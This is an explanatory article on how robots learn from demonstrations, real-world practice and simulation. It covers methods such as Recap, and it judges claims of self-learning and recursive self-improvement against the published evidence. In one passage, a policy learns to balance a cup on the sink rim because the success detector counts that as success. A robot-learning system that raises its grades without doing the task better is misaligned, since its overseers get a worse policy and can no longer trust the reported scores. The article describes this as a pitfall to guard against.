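# Self-learning robots and the speed of AI progress

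## What does it mean to say that a robot learns by itself?

Robot learning is the branch of robotics in which machines learn skills from data and practice. In the older approach, engineers program the skill. They write equations for the robot's joints, the objects around it and the forces between them, and connect separate modules for seeing, planning and moving. This works well on a factory line, where little changes. It tends to fail in a house, because nobody can describe every kitchen in advance and a small error in one module grows in the next. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open-source library for robot learning, describes the move from these hand-made models to a single program that learns its behaviour from examples and usually improves with more examples and computing power.

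People often say that robots already learn on their own and that artificial intelligence (AI) will therefore advance rapidly. Manufacturers encourage this view. In January 2026, the company 1X presented a new AI system for its home humanoid NEO. The system learns from internet-scale video, according to eWeek's *How 1X Is Teaching Its Humanoid Robot to Learn on Its Own* (2026). The company's press release, published by AAP as *1X Unveils Paradigm Shift In Humanoid AI*, described robots that could "teach themselves anything" and a faster path to general-purpose humanoids. The Robot Report, a trade publication, repeated the claim with the qualifier "eventually".

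The popular claim combines a statement about robots with a forecast about AI as a whole, and either can be true without the other. A robot arm that practises alone around the clock, taking a minute per attempt, gets 1,440 attempts a day however good its software is. After a week it may have one skill that works in one room, which is slow progress even though nobody helped. AI can also advance rapidly without any robot learning unaided. For example, a company might hire more engineers, buy more chips and collect more text, and its chatbot might get much better within the year.

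Researchers use the term recursive self-improvement for learning that also improves the way a robot learns, so that each round of practice brings more than the one before. This is a much stronger property than learning without help, and it needs separate evidence.

### A cup, an arm and a sink

A robot arm on a kitchen counter, with a camera above it, has to move a cup from the counter to the sink. The program that turns camera images and joint positions into the arm's next movement is called the *policy*. In robot learning, the policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Learning usually means changing those weights.

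One way to set them is *imitation learning*. A person steers the arm through the task by remote control (*teleoperation*), for instance with a virtual-reality headset or by moving a second arm that the first one follows. A computer records the camera images and the arm's movements. Training then adjusts the policy until it produces similar movements in similar situations. In the simplest version, the policy estimates $p(a \mid s)$, the probability that the person would take action $a$ in situation $s$. Estimating probabilities works better than averaging the recorded movements, because if half the runs pass to the left of the tap and half to the right, the average run hits the tap.

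A robot can learn a single skill by imitation from relatively few demonstrations. Cadene and colleagues report that a popular small policy called ACT performs well after as few as 50 recorded runs, but needs retraining whenever the conditions change. The number of demonstrations needed grows quickly for a wide range of skills, and *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, a survey by Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025), lists the cost of good demonstrations among the field's basic problems.

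*Reinforcement learning* (RL) replaces the example with a score. The arm tries, the score tells the training program how well the attempt went, and the program makes the more successful movements more likely. In symbols, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, perhaps 1 when the cup is first placed in the sink and 0 otherwise. The factor $\gamma$, which is just below 1, makes a quick success worth more than a late one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many attempts. The formula contains no demonstration, which is why people associate RL with robots that learn alone. In practice, an arm that starts with random movements may never touch the cup, so it never gets a reward to learn from. Engineers therefore often mix the two methods. One such mix, HIL-SERL, starts from recorded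 data and uses a trained success detector and well-timed human interventions. According to Cadene and colleagues, it reached near-perfect success on difficult manipulation tasks within one to two hours of real-world practice.

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a large policy that also reads an instruction. Given the camera image and the words "put the cup in the sink", it generates the motor commands directly. Kawaharazuka and colleagues don't count systems in which a language model only chooses among ready-made skills. Researchers hope that one VLA, trained on many chores and several kinds of robot, will need little or no new data for the next chore. The initial training takes a lot of data, though. RT-1, an early example from Google, learned from 130,000 recorded episodes covering 700 tasks.

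After each attempt the cup is in the sink, and it has to go back on the counter before the arm can practise again. This step is called the *reset*. In a *simulation*, a software copy of the kitchen, a reset takes almost no effort and thousands of copies can run at once. But simulated friction and contact only approximate real friction and contact, so a policy usually loses some of its skill when it runs on the physical arm. Researchers call that loss the sim-to-real gap.

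A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, the tasks could be to move the cup to the sink from twenty starting positions, and the score could be the share of attempts that succeed. A *time horizon* is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, often 50 per cent. Moving the cup takes a person five seconds, and cleaning the kitchen takes half an hour. A system that moves the cup in half of its attempts but almost never manages to clean the kitchen has a time horizon much closer to five seconds than to half an hour. The person's time measures only how difficult the task is, and the machine may be faster or slower.

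### Seven jobs in a learning loop

The arm can't get better at its task until seven jobs are done. A person can do each of them and, at least in principle, so can a machine.

| Job | A person does it | A machine does it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the task | An engineer picks cups for today's practice | A program picks the skill with the worst record |
| Supplying the first competent behaviour | An operator steers the arm through 50 runs | A policy from simulation or from other tasks makes a passable first try |
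| Resetting the scene | A helper puts the cup back on the counter | The arm uses a second skill to put it back |
| Judging success | A helper watches and presses a key | A trained detector reads the camera image |
| Updating the policy | An engineer selects data and starts a training run | Training starts on its own after every hundred attempts |
| Deciding whether to keep the update | An engineer compares the old and new versions | A test program runs both and keeps the better one |
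| Designing the procedure as a whole | Researchers choose the method, the score and the data | An AI system rewrites the training code |

"By itself" can refer to any row of this table or to all seven. In the weakest sense, the phrase is true of almost every learned policy, because a program calculates the weights. In the strongest sense, it means the robot needs no human teacher, helper, judge or engineer from the day it starts. Most disagreement about self-learning robots comes from people having different rows in mind.

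Announcements of self-learning robots describe different things. Reimagine Robotics, founded by former leaders of Google DeepMind's Applied Robotics team, advertises robots that "learn on the job". According to Evertiq's *Reimagine Robotics goes public with robots that ‘learn on the job’* (2026), a worker shows the robot the task, watches it try and corrects it on the spot. This removes the need for a specialist programmer, but the worker still chooses the task, supplies the first behaviour and judges the result. 1X says NEO will collect its own data, so that fewer operators have to steer it. The "robot kindergarten" in Beijing is meant to replace demonstrations with touch and trial and error, as Zhang (2026) reports in *‘Robot kindergarten’ opens in Beijing, exploring self-learning beyond human-led training*. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree promises humanoids that improve on their own,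 according to the headline *Unitree Says 'self-evolving Robots' Are Next for Humanoids* (2026).

The jobs also depend on one another, so automating one can spoil the rest. Suppose the success detector counts a cup balanced on the rim of the sink as a cup in the sink. Training will then make balancing more likely, the new policy will score higher in the test program, and the loop will keep a worse policy because no person is checking the results.

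### Acting alone and improving alone

*Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving robots, offers the most useful distinction for sorting claims that a robot learns by itself. It separates execution autonomy, the ability to carry out a task without human control, from what it calls improvement autonomy, the ability to get better without humans driving the process. Robots have made great progress in execution autonomy, but the survey finds that people still collect and review the data, diagnose unfamiliar failures, design the training and usually decide which update to adopt.

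Reimagine's robots show the difference between working autonomously and learning autonomously. They tend 3D printers overnight at a plastics business, where they remove print beds, work latches and press buttons. Nobody is at the controls, but people taught them the work beforehand, and if a robot does the same thing on the hundredth night as on the first, it has learned nothing in between. A robot can even succeed at an unfamiliar task without learning on the spot. 1X says that NEO can iron a shirt or open a sliding door without any examples of those tasks in its dataset. If so, NEO can generalise, which is valuable, but its policy may be exactly the same after ironing the shirt as before.

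Adjustment within a single attempt looks more like learning. When the cup slips, the arm detects it, loosens its grip and tries again from another side. Some systems do this systematically. CycleVLA, for example, predicts when a step is about to fail and goes back to the start of it. But if the arm begins the next morning with the same policy and memory, the cup will slip in the same way. In another survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Han, Luo and colleagues (2026) propose resetting everything that belongs to the attempt, starting an independent one, and seeing what has survived. The robot has improved only if the gain helps later attempts; otherwise it has just adapted to the moment.

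Some of what a robot learns may be stored in the *harness*, the software around the model, rather than in the model's weights. The harness includes saved notes, tools and control code. If a robot arm records a rule such as "take the cup by the rim when the handle faces the wall" and uses it the next day, it has learned something, even though its neural network is unchanged.

Zhou and colleagues turn this into a definition of physical self-improvement. The system itself must make and keep at least one change to its weights or harness, and no person may edit either of them or the procedure that changes them. The change must depend on what happened when the robot acted, in the real world or in a physics simulator. The final version must also score higher than the first on an independent test that the system can neither read nor alter. This last condition guards against cases like the cup on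 the rim, where a robot that grades its own work can raise its grades without getting better at the work.

The two surveys differ on how much human help such a definition should allow, and their similar-looking scales can mislead a reader who compares them. On Zhou's scale, which runs from L0 to L5, a system whose lasting changes depend on human corrections or labels stays at L0, along with systems that keep nothing at all. Han's scale runs from L0 to L3 and gives L1 to a system that retains a gain for later attempts; it records human involvement separately. A robot that permanently remembers a worker's correction can therefore be at L0 on Zhou's scale and L1 on Han's. Han's rule fits the question of whether a robot learns, and Zhou's is the better guide to whether it learns *by itself*. But Zhou's scale does not distinguish a robot that needed one correction in a thousand attempts from one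 that needed one in three.

A robot can retain what it learns and still improve only at the task it practised, so it also matters whether the gain extends to other tasks. In Zhou's scheme, a task is a sequence of skills. Taking a cup from a different table is the same task in a new setting, while taking one from a closed cabinet is a different task, because the arm must also open a door. The survey applies this distinction to the evaluations of seven prominent systems and finds improvement across tasks in only two. Four others were tested on the same sequence of skills they had practised, and the published protocol for the remaining system does not make clear whether it was too.

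Recursive self-improvement asks for more again, since the procedure that produces the gains has to improve as well. Slightly condensed, one round in the scheme of Zhou and colleagues is

$$(R_{k+1}, \Phi_{k+1}) = \Phi_k(R_k, \Phi_k, D_{k+1}),$$

where $k$ counts the rounds, $R$ stands for the robot's weights and harness together, $D$ for the stored experience and $\Phi$ for the improvement procedure, which proposes changes and decides which to keep. Because $\Phi$ is on both sides, a round may change the procedure along with the robot. Usually it does not. The weights and harness change while $\Phi$ stays as its designers left it, and that puts a limit on what practice can add. Han and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns to grasp. If it updates its policy after failed grasps, its ability has changed. If the system also detects that its data contain too few slips, changes the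 way it selects practice and uses the new selection from then on, the change has reached the learning process.

Higher success rates don't show that the new learning process is better, because the robot may simply have more experience by then. A fair test starts the old and new processes from the same policy, with the same data and budget, and compares the resulting robots. Zhou and colleagues found no system in the literature they surveyed that had demonstrated recursive self-improvement in this sense. This may be partly because hardly anyone has run the test, which requires many repeated trials on real hardware and has no robot benchmark yet. Until a system passes it, a robot's ability to learn unaided is not evidence that its learning will speed up.

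## How does a robot get better by practising in the real world?

Most robots that practise have first learned by copying people. In *π∗0.6* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence announced a model that learns from practice. According to the announcement, demonstrations alone can fairly easily produce a robot that succeeds half of the time, but getting it to succeed every time is very hard. A robot arm that drops half the cups it picks up is no use in a kitchen, so researchers use practice mainly to make robots more reliable. Practice can also make a robot faster than the people it copied.

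### Why small errors grow

A policy trained by imitation has data only on the situations its operator got into, and a skilled operator rarely makes mistakes. Suppose the arm grips a cup a centimetre too far to the left, and the cup hangs at an angle that occurs in none of the recorded runs. The policy's next movement is then more likely to be wrong, and by a wider margin, which leads to a situation even less like the recorded ones. Researchers call these *compounding errors*.

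Some arithmetic shows why the last few per cent are so hard to get. Suppose that moving the cup takes 200 small decisions, and that at each one the arm has a chance $\varepsilon$ of making a mistake it can't recover from. Its chance of success is $(1-\varepsilon)^{200}$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.35 per cent, the arm succeeds about half the time. To succeed 99 times in 100, it needs an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.005 per cent, roughly seventy times lower.

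The alternative is to teach the arm to recover from slips. If it never gets back on course, a slip at step $t$ of a $T$-step task spoils the remaining $T-t$ steps. When the chance $\varepsilon$ of a slip at each step is small, this adds up to about $\varepsilon T^2/2$ bad steps per attempt. If the arm recovers immediately, there are only about $\varepsilon T$ bad steps, so doubling the length of the task doubles their number instead of quadrupling it.

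A robot arm can learn to recover from slips only if its training data include them, and its own failed attempts include many. If it copied those attempts, it would learn to repeat the mistakes. Either a person has to show it the right movement, or the training program has to identify which movements in a failed attempt were good and which were bad, as reinforcement learning does.

### Finding the action that caused a failure

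At each step $t$ the robot is in a state $s_t$, which in practice means whatever its cameras and joint sensors report. It takes an action $a_t$ and gets a reward $r_t$. The sum of the rewards over a whole attempt is the *return*. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, the paper behind Physical Intelligence's announcement, use a reward that suits almost any task:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step of a successful attempt} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failed attempt} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step.} \end{cases}$$

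$C_{\text{fail}}$ is large, so any failure scores worse than a slow success. The penalty of 1 per step makes a quick success score better than a slow one. The factor $\gamma$ had the same effect in the earlier formula for RL, and the team leaves it out here.

The *value function* gives the return that the robot can expect from a state onwards if it carries on with its present policy $\pi$:

$$V^\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}\right].$$

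The *advantage* of an action is the difference between how things look after the action and how they looked before it. Looking one step ahead, it is

$$A^\pi(s_t, a_t) = r_t + V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t).$$

The training program can use these two quantities to tackle *credit assignment*, which means working out which action caused the result. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that picks up an espresso machine's portafilter, the metal basket with a handle, at the wrong angle and later can't push it into the machine. Credit assignment here means tracing the failed insertion back to the grasp.

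The same thing can happen with the cup. Suppose the task has four steps (grasp, lift, carry, lower) and a failure costs 20. The arm grasps the cup well in 75 per cent of attempts and then succeeds 90 per cent of the time. In the other 25 per cent it grasps the cup too low and succeeds only 10 per cent of the time. Overall it succeeds in 70 per cent of attempts, so the value at the start is $-3 - 0.3 \times 20 = -9$. After a good grasp the value is $-2 - 0.1 \times 20 = -4$, and after a low one it is $-2 - 0.9 \times 20 = -20$. In an attempt that starts with a low grasp and ends with a dropped cup, the calculation goes like this:

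| Action | Value before | Reward | Value after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp the cup too low | −9 | −1 | −20 | −12 |
| Lift | −20 | −1 | −19 | 0 |
| Carry | −19 | −1 | −18 | 0 |
| Lower (the cup slips) | −18 | −20 | 0 (end) | −2 |

The return is −23, which is 14 below the expected return at the start, and the grasp accounts for 12 of those 14. The training program doesn't penalize lifting and carrying, which went normally, but it would discourage them too if it marked down the whole attempt. A good grasp has an advantage of $-1 - 4 + 9 = +4$, so the program makes good grasps more common.

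A second neural network has to estimate the values −4 and −20 from past attempts. If those attempts include few low grasps, the network may identify the wrong step as the mistake.

### From 580,000 grasps to a few hundred attempts

The principles have been known for decades, and Google was early to apply them to real robots on a large scale. In 2016 it had a group of robot arms practise grasping. Its 2018 system, QT-Opt, trained on more than 580,000 real grasps, according to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026). A single arm making one attempt a minute would need 13 months to make that many. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the large systems of that period mostly practised short movements and learned largely from scratch.

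Today's systems usually start practising with a VLA that can already do the task some of the time, so they need far fewer attempts on the robot. However, collecting the demonstrations used to train the VLA also takes a lot of work. The best-documented example is Recap (short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies"), which Physical Intelligence presented in November 2025. It produces a model called π∗0.6.

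### How Recap works

Recap begins with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and several kinds of robot. The team first uses them to train a value function, a network with about 670 million weights that estimates how many steps remain until the task is done, based on the camera images and the instruction. Then the team trains the VLA, which has about five billion weights, on the same demonstrations together with the value function's ratings. Researchers call this *offline* RL because the program learns from stored data without making new attempts.

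The team then trains the robot on demonstrations of the particular task, such as making an espresso. At this stage the team treats every recorded action as good, so the training is ordinary imitation. This produces a first policy competent enough to make practice worthwhile.

The robots then attempt the task, and a person records whether each attempt succeeded. In some attempts the robot works alone, while in others an expert watches and takes over by remote control when something goes wrong. These corrections show the policy how to recover from the situations it actually gets into, which ordinary demonstrations rarely do. But an expert can't always intervene at the right moment, and Amin and colleagues don't expect interventions to improve subtle things such as overall speed.

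After a batch of attempts, the team retrains the value function on all the data for the task. It then estimates each action's advantage by comparing the value before the action with the value 50 steps later, about one second at the robot's 50 commands per second. The actions with the highest advantages count as good. The team usually sets the threshold so that about 40 per cent of the new data pass. For folding T-shirts, where the first policy was reliable but slow, it let only about 10 per cent pass so that the robot would learn from its quickest movements. Human corrections always count as good, whatever the value function predicts.

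Finally, the team retrains the VLA on all the data, including the failures. With each action, the model gets an extra line of text, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", so it learns to tell good actions from bad ones. When the robot is working, the model always gets the positive line. Keeping the failures is more work than discarding them, but large models tend to generalise better with more data, and a failed attempt can contain many good movements.

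Bayes' rule shows why the extra line helps:

$$\pi(a \mid s, \text{good}) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\; p(\text{good} \mid s, a)}{p(\text{good} \mid s)}.$$

Suppose the arm that grasps the cup well 75 per cent of the time has an imperfect value function, which labels 90 per cent of the good grasps as good, but also 10 per cent of the low ones. If the policy now produces only the kind of grasp labelled good, the share of good grasps rises to $0.675/(0.675+0.025)$, or about 96 per cent. The arm's success rate rises from 70 to about 87 per cent without any new demonstrations.

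The formula also implies that Recap can't teach the arm to grasp the cup properly if the arm never does so, because $\pi(a \mid s)$ is zero for the good grasp and stays zero. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their system explores fairly naively. It finds new solutions through random variation in the policy or through human demonstrations.

The team can repeat the round of practice and retraining. Each time, it starts again from the pretrained networks and adds the new data to the old, to keep the policy from drifting. In the conference version of *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) report that a round takes an average of about 200 hours on one of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a range from 20 to 520. Only the data change from round to round, so Han and colleagues discuss Recap among the methods that update a policy rather than those that revise the learning process.

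### What Recap achieved

The tests measured the success rate and the *throughput*, which is the number of successful completions per hour. In the table, "corrected" means that an expert intervened during the attempt.

| Task and time limit | Practice data | Change after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts, 200 seconds | 300 unaided attempts per round, two rounds | Success above 90 per cent after one round; throughput up 50 per cent after two |
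| Fold varied laundry, tested on a button-up shirt, 500 seconds | 450 unaided and 287 corrected attempts | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved; success still below 90 per cent |
| Make a double espresso, 200 seconds | 414 unaided and 429 corrected attempts, one round | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved; success above 90 per cent |
| Build, label and stack a cardboard box, 600 seconds | 600 unaided and 360 corrected attempts per round, two rounds | Throughput fell at first, then doubled; about 90 per cent success at folding and at labelling |

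The baseline is the same model after training on demonstrations of the task but before any practice. It is a fairly demanding baseline, since that model did better than the versions without those demonstrations. The espresso policy needed 843 practice attempts, compared with 580,000 for QT-Opt. Making an espresso takes much longer than grasping an object, so the saving in robot time is proportionally smaller than the saving in attempts, but still large.

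It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from practice rather than from expert corrections. An expert intervened in about half of the espresso attempts. The T-shirt result is clearer evidence for practice, because the robots practised without corrections and still became 50 per cent more productive. For the 2026 version, the team also trained a T-shirt policy without any unaided attempts, and it performed worse than the full method. Amin and colleagues add that how much corrections help, compared with unaided practice, depends on the task.

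The team also compared Recap with two established ways of using ratings to improve a policy. Advantage-weighted regression copies highly rated actions more strongly than the rest, while PPO changes the weights directly to make those actions more likely. With the same data, both had much lower throughput than Recap on the T-shirt task. The comparison is less convincing for PPO because it normally relies on a steady supply of fresh attempts, and here it had to learn from a stored batch.

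Physical Intelligence ran all of these tests itself. It used a specialist policy for each task, tested each policy in the setting where that policy had practised, and had human raters decide what counted as a success. The company also had one robot make espresso for 13 hours and another fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. These runs are good evidence of endurance, but they weren't controlled comparisons.

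Some of the claims also conflict. According to the announcement, practice more than doubled the espresso success rate. But if practice halved the failures, as in the paper, and the final success rate was above 90 per cent, the robot must have succeeded about 80 per cent of the time beforehand, a rate that could not have doubled. The paper's more modest figure is safer.

A test in which a robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up has a similar problem. The robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time after two rounds of 600 attempts each, and the main text presents this as learning without human corrections. But the appendix lists about 1,000 unaided attempts and 658 corrected ones for the same experiment. Recap evidently removed the fault, but this isn't good evidence that it did so without human corrections.

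An independent replication would settle some of these questions, but there doesn't seem to be one yet. *RePO-VLA* (2026), which presents a competing method, did not have access to Recap's official code or model weights. It adapted an open-source reproduction to a different robot and compared only the part that learns from advantage labels, using a fixed set of stored data. It left out the loop of repeated practice and warns against reading the result as proof that either method is better. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, still uses Recap as its main example of RL on deployed robots becoming practical at scale, but that assessment rests on the company's own figures.

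### Correcting a frozen policy

Recap retrains the whole VLA for each task. This takes a lot of computing, and aggressive retraining can damage the model's ability to do other things, a risk that the researchers behind *Dejavu* (2025) give as a reason for leaving the large model alone. The main cheaper alternative is *residual learning*. Engineers freeze the VLA and train a small second network that adds a correction to each movement:

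$$a = a^{\text{VLA}} + \Delta a.$$

Suppose the VLA always places the gripper a centimetre to the left of the cup's handle. The small network only has to learn to move the gripper a centimetre to the right in that situation. This takes much less data than learning the whole task, including what a cup is and where the sink is.

The idea of adding learned corrections to an existing controller is older than VLAs. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) traces it to 2019 work by Johannink and colleagues. Engineers usually start the correction at zero, so that the robot at first behaves exactly as before, and limit its size so that a bad correction can do little harm. Some add a further safeguard, as in *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026), where the robot uses the VLA's own movement whenever the small network's value estimate predicts too little benefit from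 the correction.

Limiting the size of the correction also limits what the robot can learn. Shifting the gripper by a centimetre won't help if the VLA reaches for the wrong cup. As with any RL, the robot also needs to succeed occasionally from the start. *EXIMO* (2026) therefore improves the VLA by other means before training the residual. Recap also depends on a competent start, but a human correction can change its entire policy, while a residual can only adjust what the frozen model proposes.

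Several variants try to get around these limits, and *VLaRL* (2026), whose own method trains the residual in simulation, summarises some of them. ResFiT trains the correction directly on the physical robot. RL Token also keeps the VLA frozen, but gives a small network a compact summary of what the VLA has computed from its inputs. PLD uses the corrected robot to produce better runs and then trains the VLA on them, so the large model itself improves.

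### Results from other groups

Since Recap, other groups have reported similar gains from real-world practice, often with more robots. Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, used 16 two-armed robots to train one policy on eight tasks, including restocking shelves, brewing tea and mixing cocktails. Some tasks took three to five minutes. The policy reached an average success rate of 95 per cent, typically after a few hours of practice, and improved most on the long tasks. As with Recap, people could intervene.

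AgiBot's method, Learning While Deploying, differs from Recap in two ways that matter for the speed of learning. Recap collects a batch of attempts, stops and retrains, whereas AgiBot's system updates the policy while the robots work. It also uses one policy for all eight tasks instead of a specialist for each. To choose between actions, it estimates the whole range of possible returns. If one attempt in ten succeeds from a difficult position, the average return is low, but the full range still shows that success is possible.

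More robots mean more practice in the same time. *SOP* (2026) describes the system that Learning While Deploying builds on. After three hours of training, that system had a success rate of 80.5 per cent with one robot and 92.5 per cent with four. The four robots learned faster, but they had four times as many robot-hours of practice, so this doesn't mean that they learned more from each attempt.

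*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used a simpler method on up to 96 robots. After an initial phase with human demonstrations and corrections, the robots learn only by copying their own successful attempts. The program uses failures to choose which successes they copy most often. It takes up to three seconds of observations from just before a failure, finds the most similar moments (usually ten) in successful attempts, and trains more heavily on what the robots did there. People still label the outcomes and reset the scene, but they no longer have to demonstrate the right movement.

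On five tasks, the resulting policies succeeded in 93.3 to 99.2 per cent of trials. The 120 trials per task ran on two robots that had contributed no training data, so the skills carried over to other machines. In a phone-packaging task, the success rate rose from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent, as failures fell from 25 in 120 trials to 2. The improvement is clear, but with only two failures, the true failure rate could plausibly be from well under 1 per cent to almost 6. The three-second window is also only a rough answer to the credit-assignment problem, because if a robot grasps a portafilter badly and fails to insert it a minute later, the grasp lies outside the window.

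Companies report improvements of about the same size. According to Humanoid's *KinetIQ Ascend*, a few days of practice raised the success rate from 80 to 98 per cent at picking items out of a cluttered box and from 78 to 99 per cent at lifting a box with both arms. The robot also learned to feed steel rings to a machine at one and a half times the speed of the human demonstrations. Humanoid suggests that its method will scale to 100 per cent reliability. This is a much bolder claim, because it extends a trend, with support from simulations, to failures too rare to appear in a short test.

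Much smaller projects also get results. Jesse Zhang and Abrar Anwar of the University of Southern California describe ReWiND, in which a second network scores the robot's progress from video. One hour of practice with that score as the reward made policies about five times as good. But a large multiple is easier to reach from a weak start, and it is weak evidence that the robot is reliable enough to work without supervision.

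*Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Lei, 2025) reports the strongest reliability figures, for a system called RL-100. The system combines imitation, practice on stored data and a short final phase of live practice. It succeeded in all 900 trials across seven tasks, and a robot using it served orange juice in a shopping centre for seven hours without a failure. These results also come from the developers' own tests. When the developers changed the conditions without retraining the system, its average success rate was 92.5 per cent. The average was 86.7 per cent for changes that required one to three hours of further training.

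## What can a robot learn in simulation or in a learned model of the world?

Practice on a physical robot is slow and can break things, and these problems are worse for walking robots. Reinforcement learning typically needs tens of millions of interactions to produce a stable gait, according to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025). On hardware, that would take months of continuous operation. The joints would wear, and a person would always have to be there to pick the robot up when it fell. Nearly all researchers who work on walking therefore train the policy in a simulator and then transfer it to the robot.

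A simulator calculates, many times a second, how a modelled robot and the objects around it move when the robot's motors apply force. Engineers can reset it easily and run copies in parallel, and a fall does no damage. The simulator also contains exact values for quantities that a real robot can only estimate, such as the friction under each foot, and the training program can use them to give more precise feedback.

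### Years of practice in a day

If $N$ copies run in parallel, each at $k$ times the speed of real life, then one day of computing produces

$$\frac{N \times k}{365}$$

years of experience. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, used 16,384 copies to train a humanoid to follow recorded human movements such as a dance. At $k = 1$, that many copies gain about 45 years of experience a day. The same number of simulated kitchen arms, each making one attempt a minute, would make 23.6 million attempts a day instead of 1,440. They would get through QT-Opt's 580,000 grasps in 35 minutes.

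$k$ depends on the hardware and on how complicated the scene is. *Isaac Lab* (2025), which describes a widely used simulator from Nvidia, measures speed as the number of simulated steps divided by the time spent on simulation and learning together. Suppose a system manages 100,000 steps a second and the robot makes 50 decisions a second. Each second of computing then yields 2,000 seconds of experience, so a day of computing yields about five and a half years. Smaller time steps make the physics more accurate but slow the simulation down.

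These simulated years are also less varied than real ones. All the copies use the same equations, so an error in how they model friction would affect all 45 years of practice.

### How a humanoid learns to walk

Seo and colleagues at Amazon trained walking policies for two commercial humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1. Training took 15 minutes on a single gaming graphics card. Part of the speed comes from learning algorithms that, unlike PPO, reuse earlier experience.

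Engineers start with a simulated body that has the same joints, masses and motors as the real robot. The policy gets a new target speed and direction every ten seconds, and in a fifth of cases the target is to stand still. An attempt lasts at most 20 seconds and ends early if any part except a foot touches the ground.

The engineers then write the reward. Earlier rewards often had more than 20 terms, many of which prescribed the robot's posture. The Amazon team uses fewer than ten. The robot gains points for matching the target speed, lifting its feet to a suitable height and not falling. It loses points for extreme joint positions, crossed feet, a tilted torso and jerky commands. The penalties start small and grow as the robot stays up for longer, so early training mostly teaches the robot not to fall.

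Next comes *domain randomisation*. Engineers vary the simulated physics from one attempt to the next, and training looks for the policy with the best average result across all the variations:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[J_\xi(\pi)\right].$$

Here $\xi$ is one set of physical properties, $p(\xi)$ is the range from which the program draws them, and $J_\xi(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in a world with those properties. The Amazon team varied friction, body mass, motor response and the delay between command and movement. It also put the simulated robots on rough ground and pushed them every few seconds.

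For example, suppose the real floor has a friction coefficient of 0.6, but the engineers think it is 0.8. A policy that has practised only at 0.8 may push off too hard and slip. If it has practised at everything from 0.4 to 1.0, the real floor falls within the range it has trained on. But training is harder and slower, because the robot has to find a gait that works on all of these floors.

Finally, the engineers copy the policy to the physical robot. In the Amazon tests, both robot models walked, and the G1 also performed a dance of more than two minutes. These tests show that the transfer works, but not how reliably, because the measurements come from the simulator and the paper reports no count of falls on the real robots. The 15 minutes also cover only one training run. When the real robot stumbles, engineers have to work out what the simulation got wrong, correct it and train again,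 usually several times.

### Why a shirt is harder than a floor

The simulator doesn't have to be right for this to work. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, measure the sim-to-real gap as the difference between the policy's expected returns in the two worlds:

$$G = \left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right|.$$

A policy that copes with a wide range of friction can have a $G$ near zero even when the simulated friction is wrong. Walking suits this approach because the feet touch a mostly hard surface in a few places, joint and balance sensors can supply most of the necessary information, and the robot can often correct a poor step with the next one.

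Handling objects depends much more on the details of contact. A cup in a gripper may stick, slip or come loose, and the material deforms under pressure. To save computing time, simulators usually reduce contact to a few points or to imaginary springs. A grasp may then be unstable in the simulator but hold in reality, or the other way round. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot data, therefore considers errors in friction, contact and deformation harder to remove than errors in the robot's geometry, which engineers can often fix by measuring the robot carefully. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of robot hands, warns that simplified contact also keeps policies from learning to use detailed tactile feedback.

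Clutter also makes perception harder outside simulation. The simulator has a perfect outline of every object, including a cup behind a kettle, while a real camera sees only part of the cup's handle. *Fail2Progress* (2025) notes that accurate outlines are especially hard to get from partial views of crowded scenes.

Cloth combines these difficulties because a shirt has no fixed shape and hides parts of itself, yet recent results are better than this suggests. *SimWeaver* (2026) trained a separate policy for each of five tasks on 200 simulated demonstrations and ran it on a real two-armed robot without further training. The robot succeeded in 91.3 per cent of trials on average, ranging from 82.6 per cent for flattening a T-shirt to 100 per cent for grasping thin silk. Each task had only 23 trials, so the true rate for the T-shirt could plausibly be anywhere from 63 to 93 per cent. In *RotateIt!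 Fast and Reliable Single-Arm Garment Unfolding via Online-Adaptive Dynamic Rotation* (2026), the first-attempt coverage score was only 3.3 percentage points lower for real garments than for unfamiliar simulated ones.

*FabricBench* (2026) tests whether results in simulation predict results in reality. It starts with π0.5, an older VLA from Physical Intelligence, which failed every real trial before training on simulated fabric. After that training, the ranking of six tasks by success rate was almost the same in simulation and reality. The rank correlation was 0.94, equivalent to two neighbouring tasks swapping places. Researchers can therefore use the simulator to find out which tasks are hard, but the ranking doesn't show how much performance the robot loses on each task in reality.

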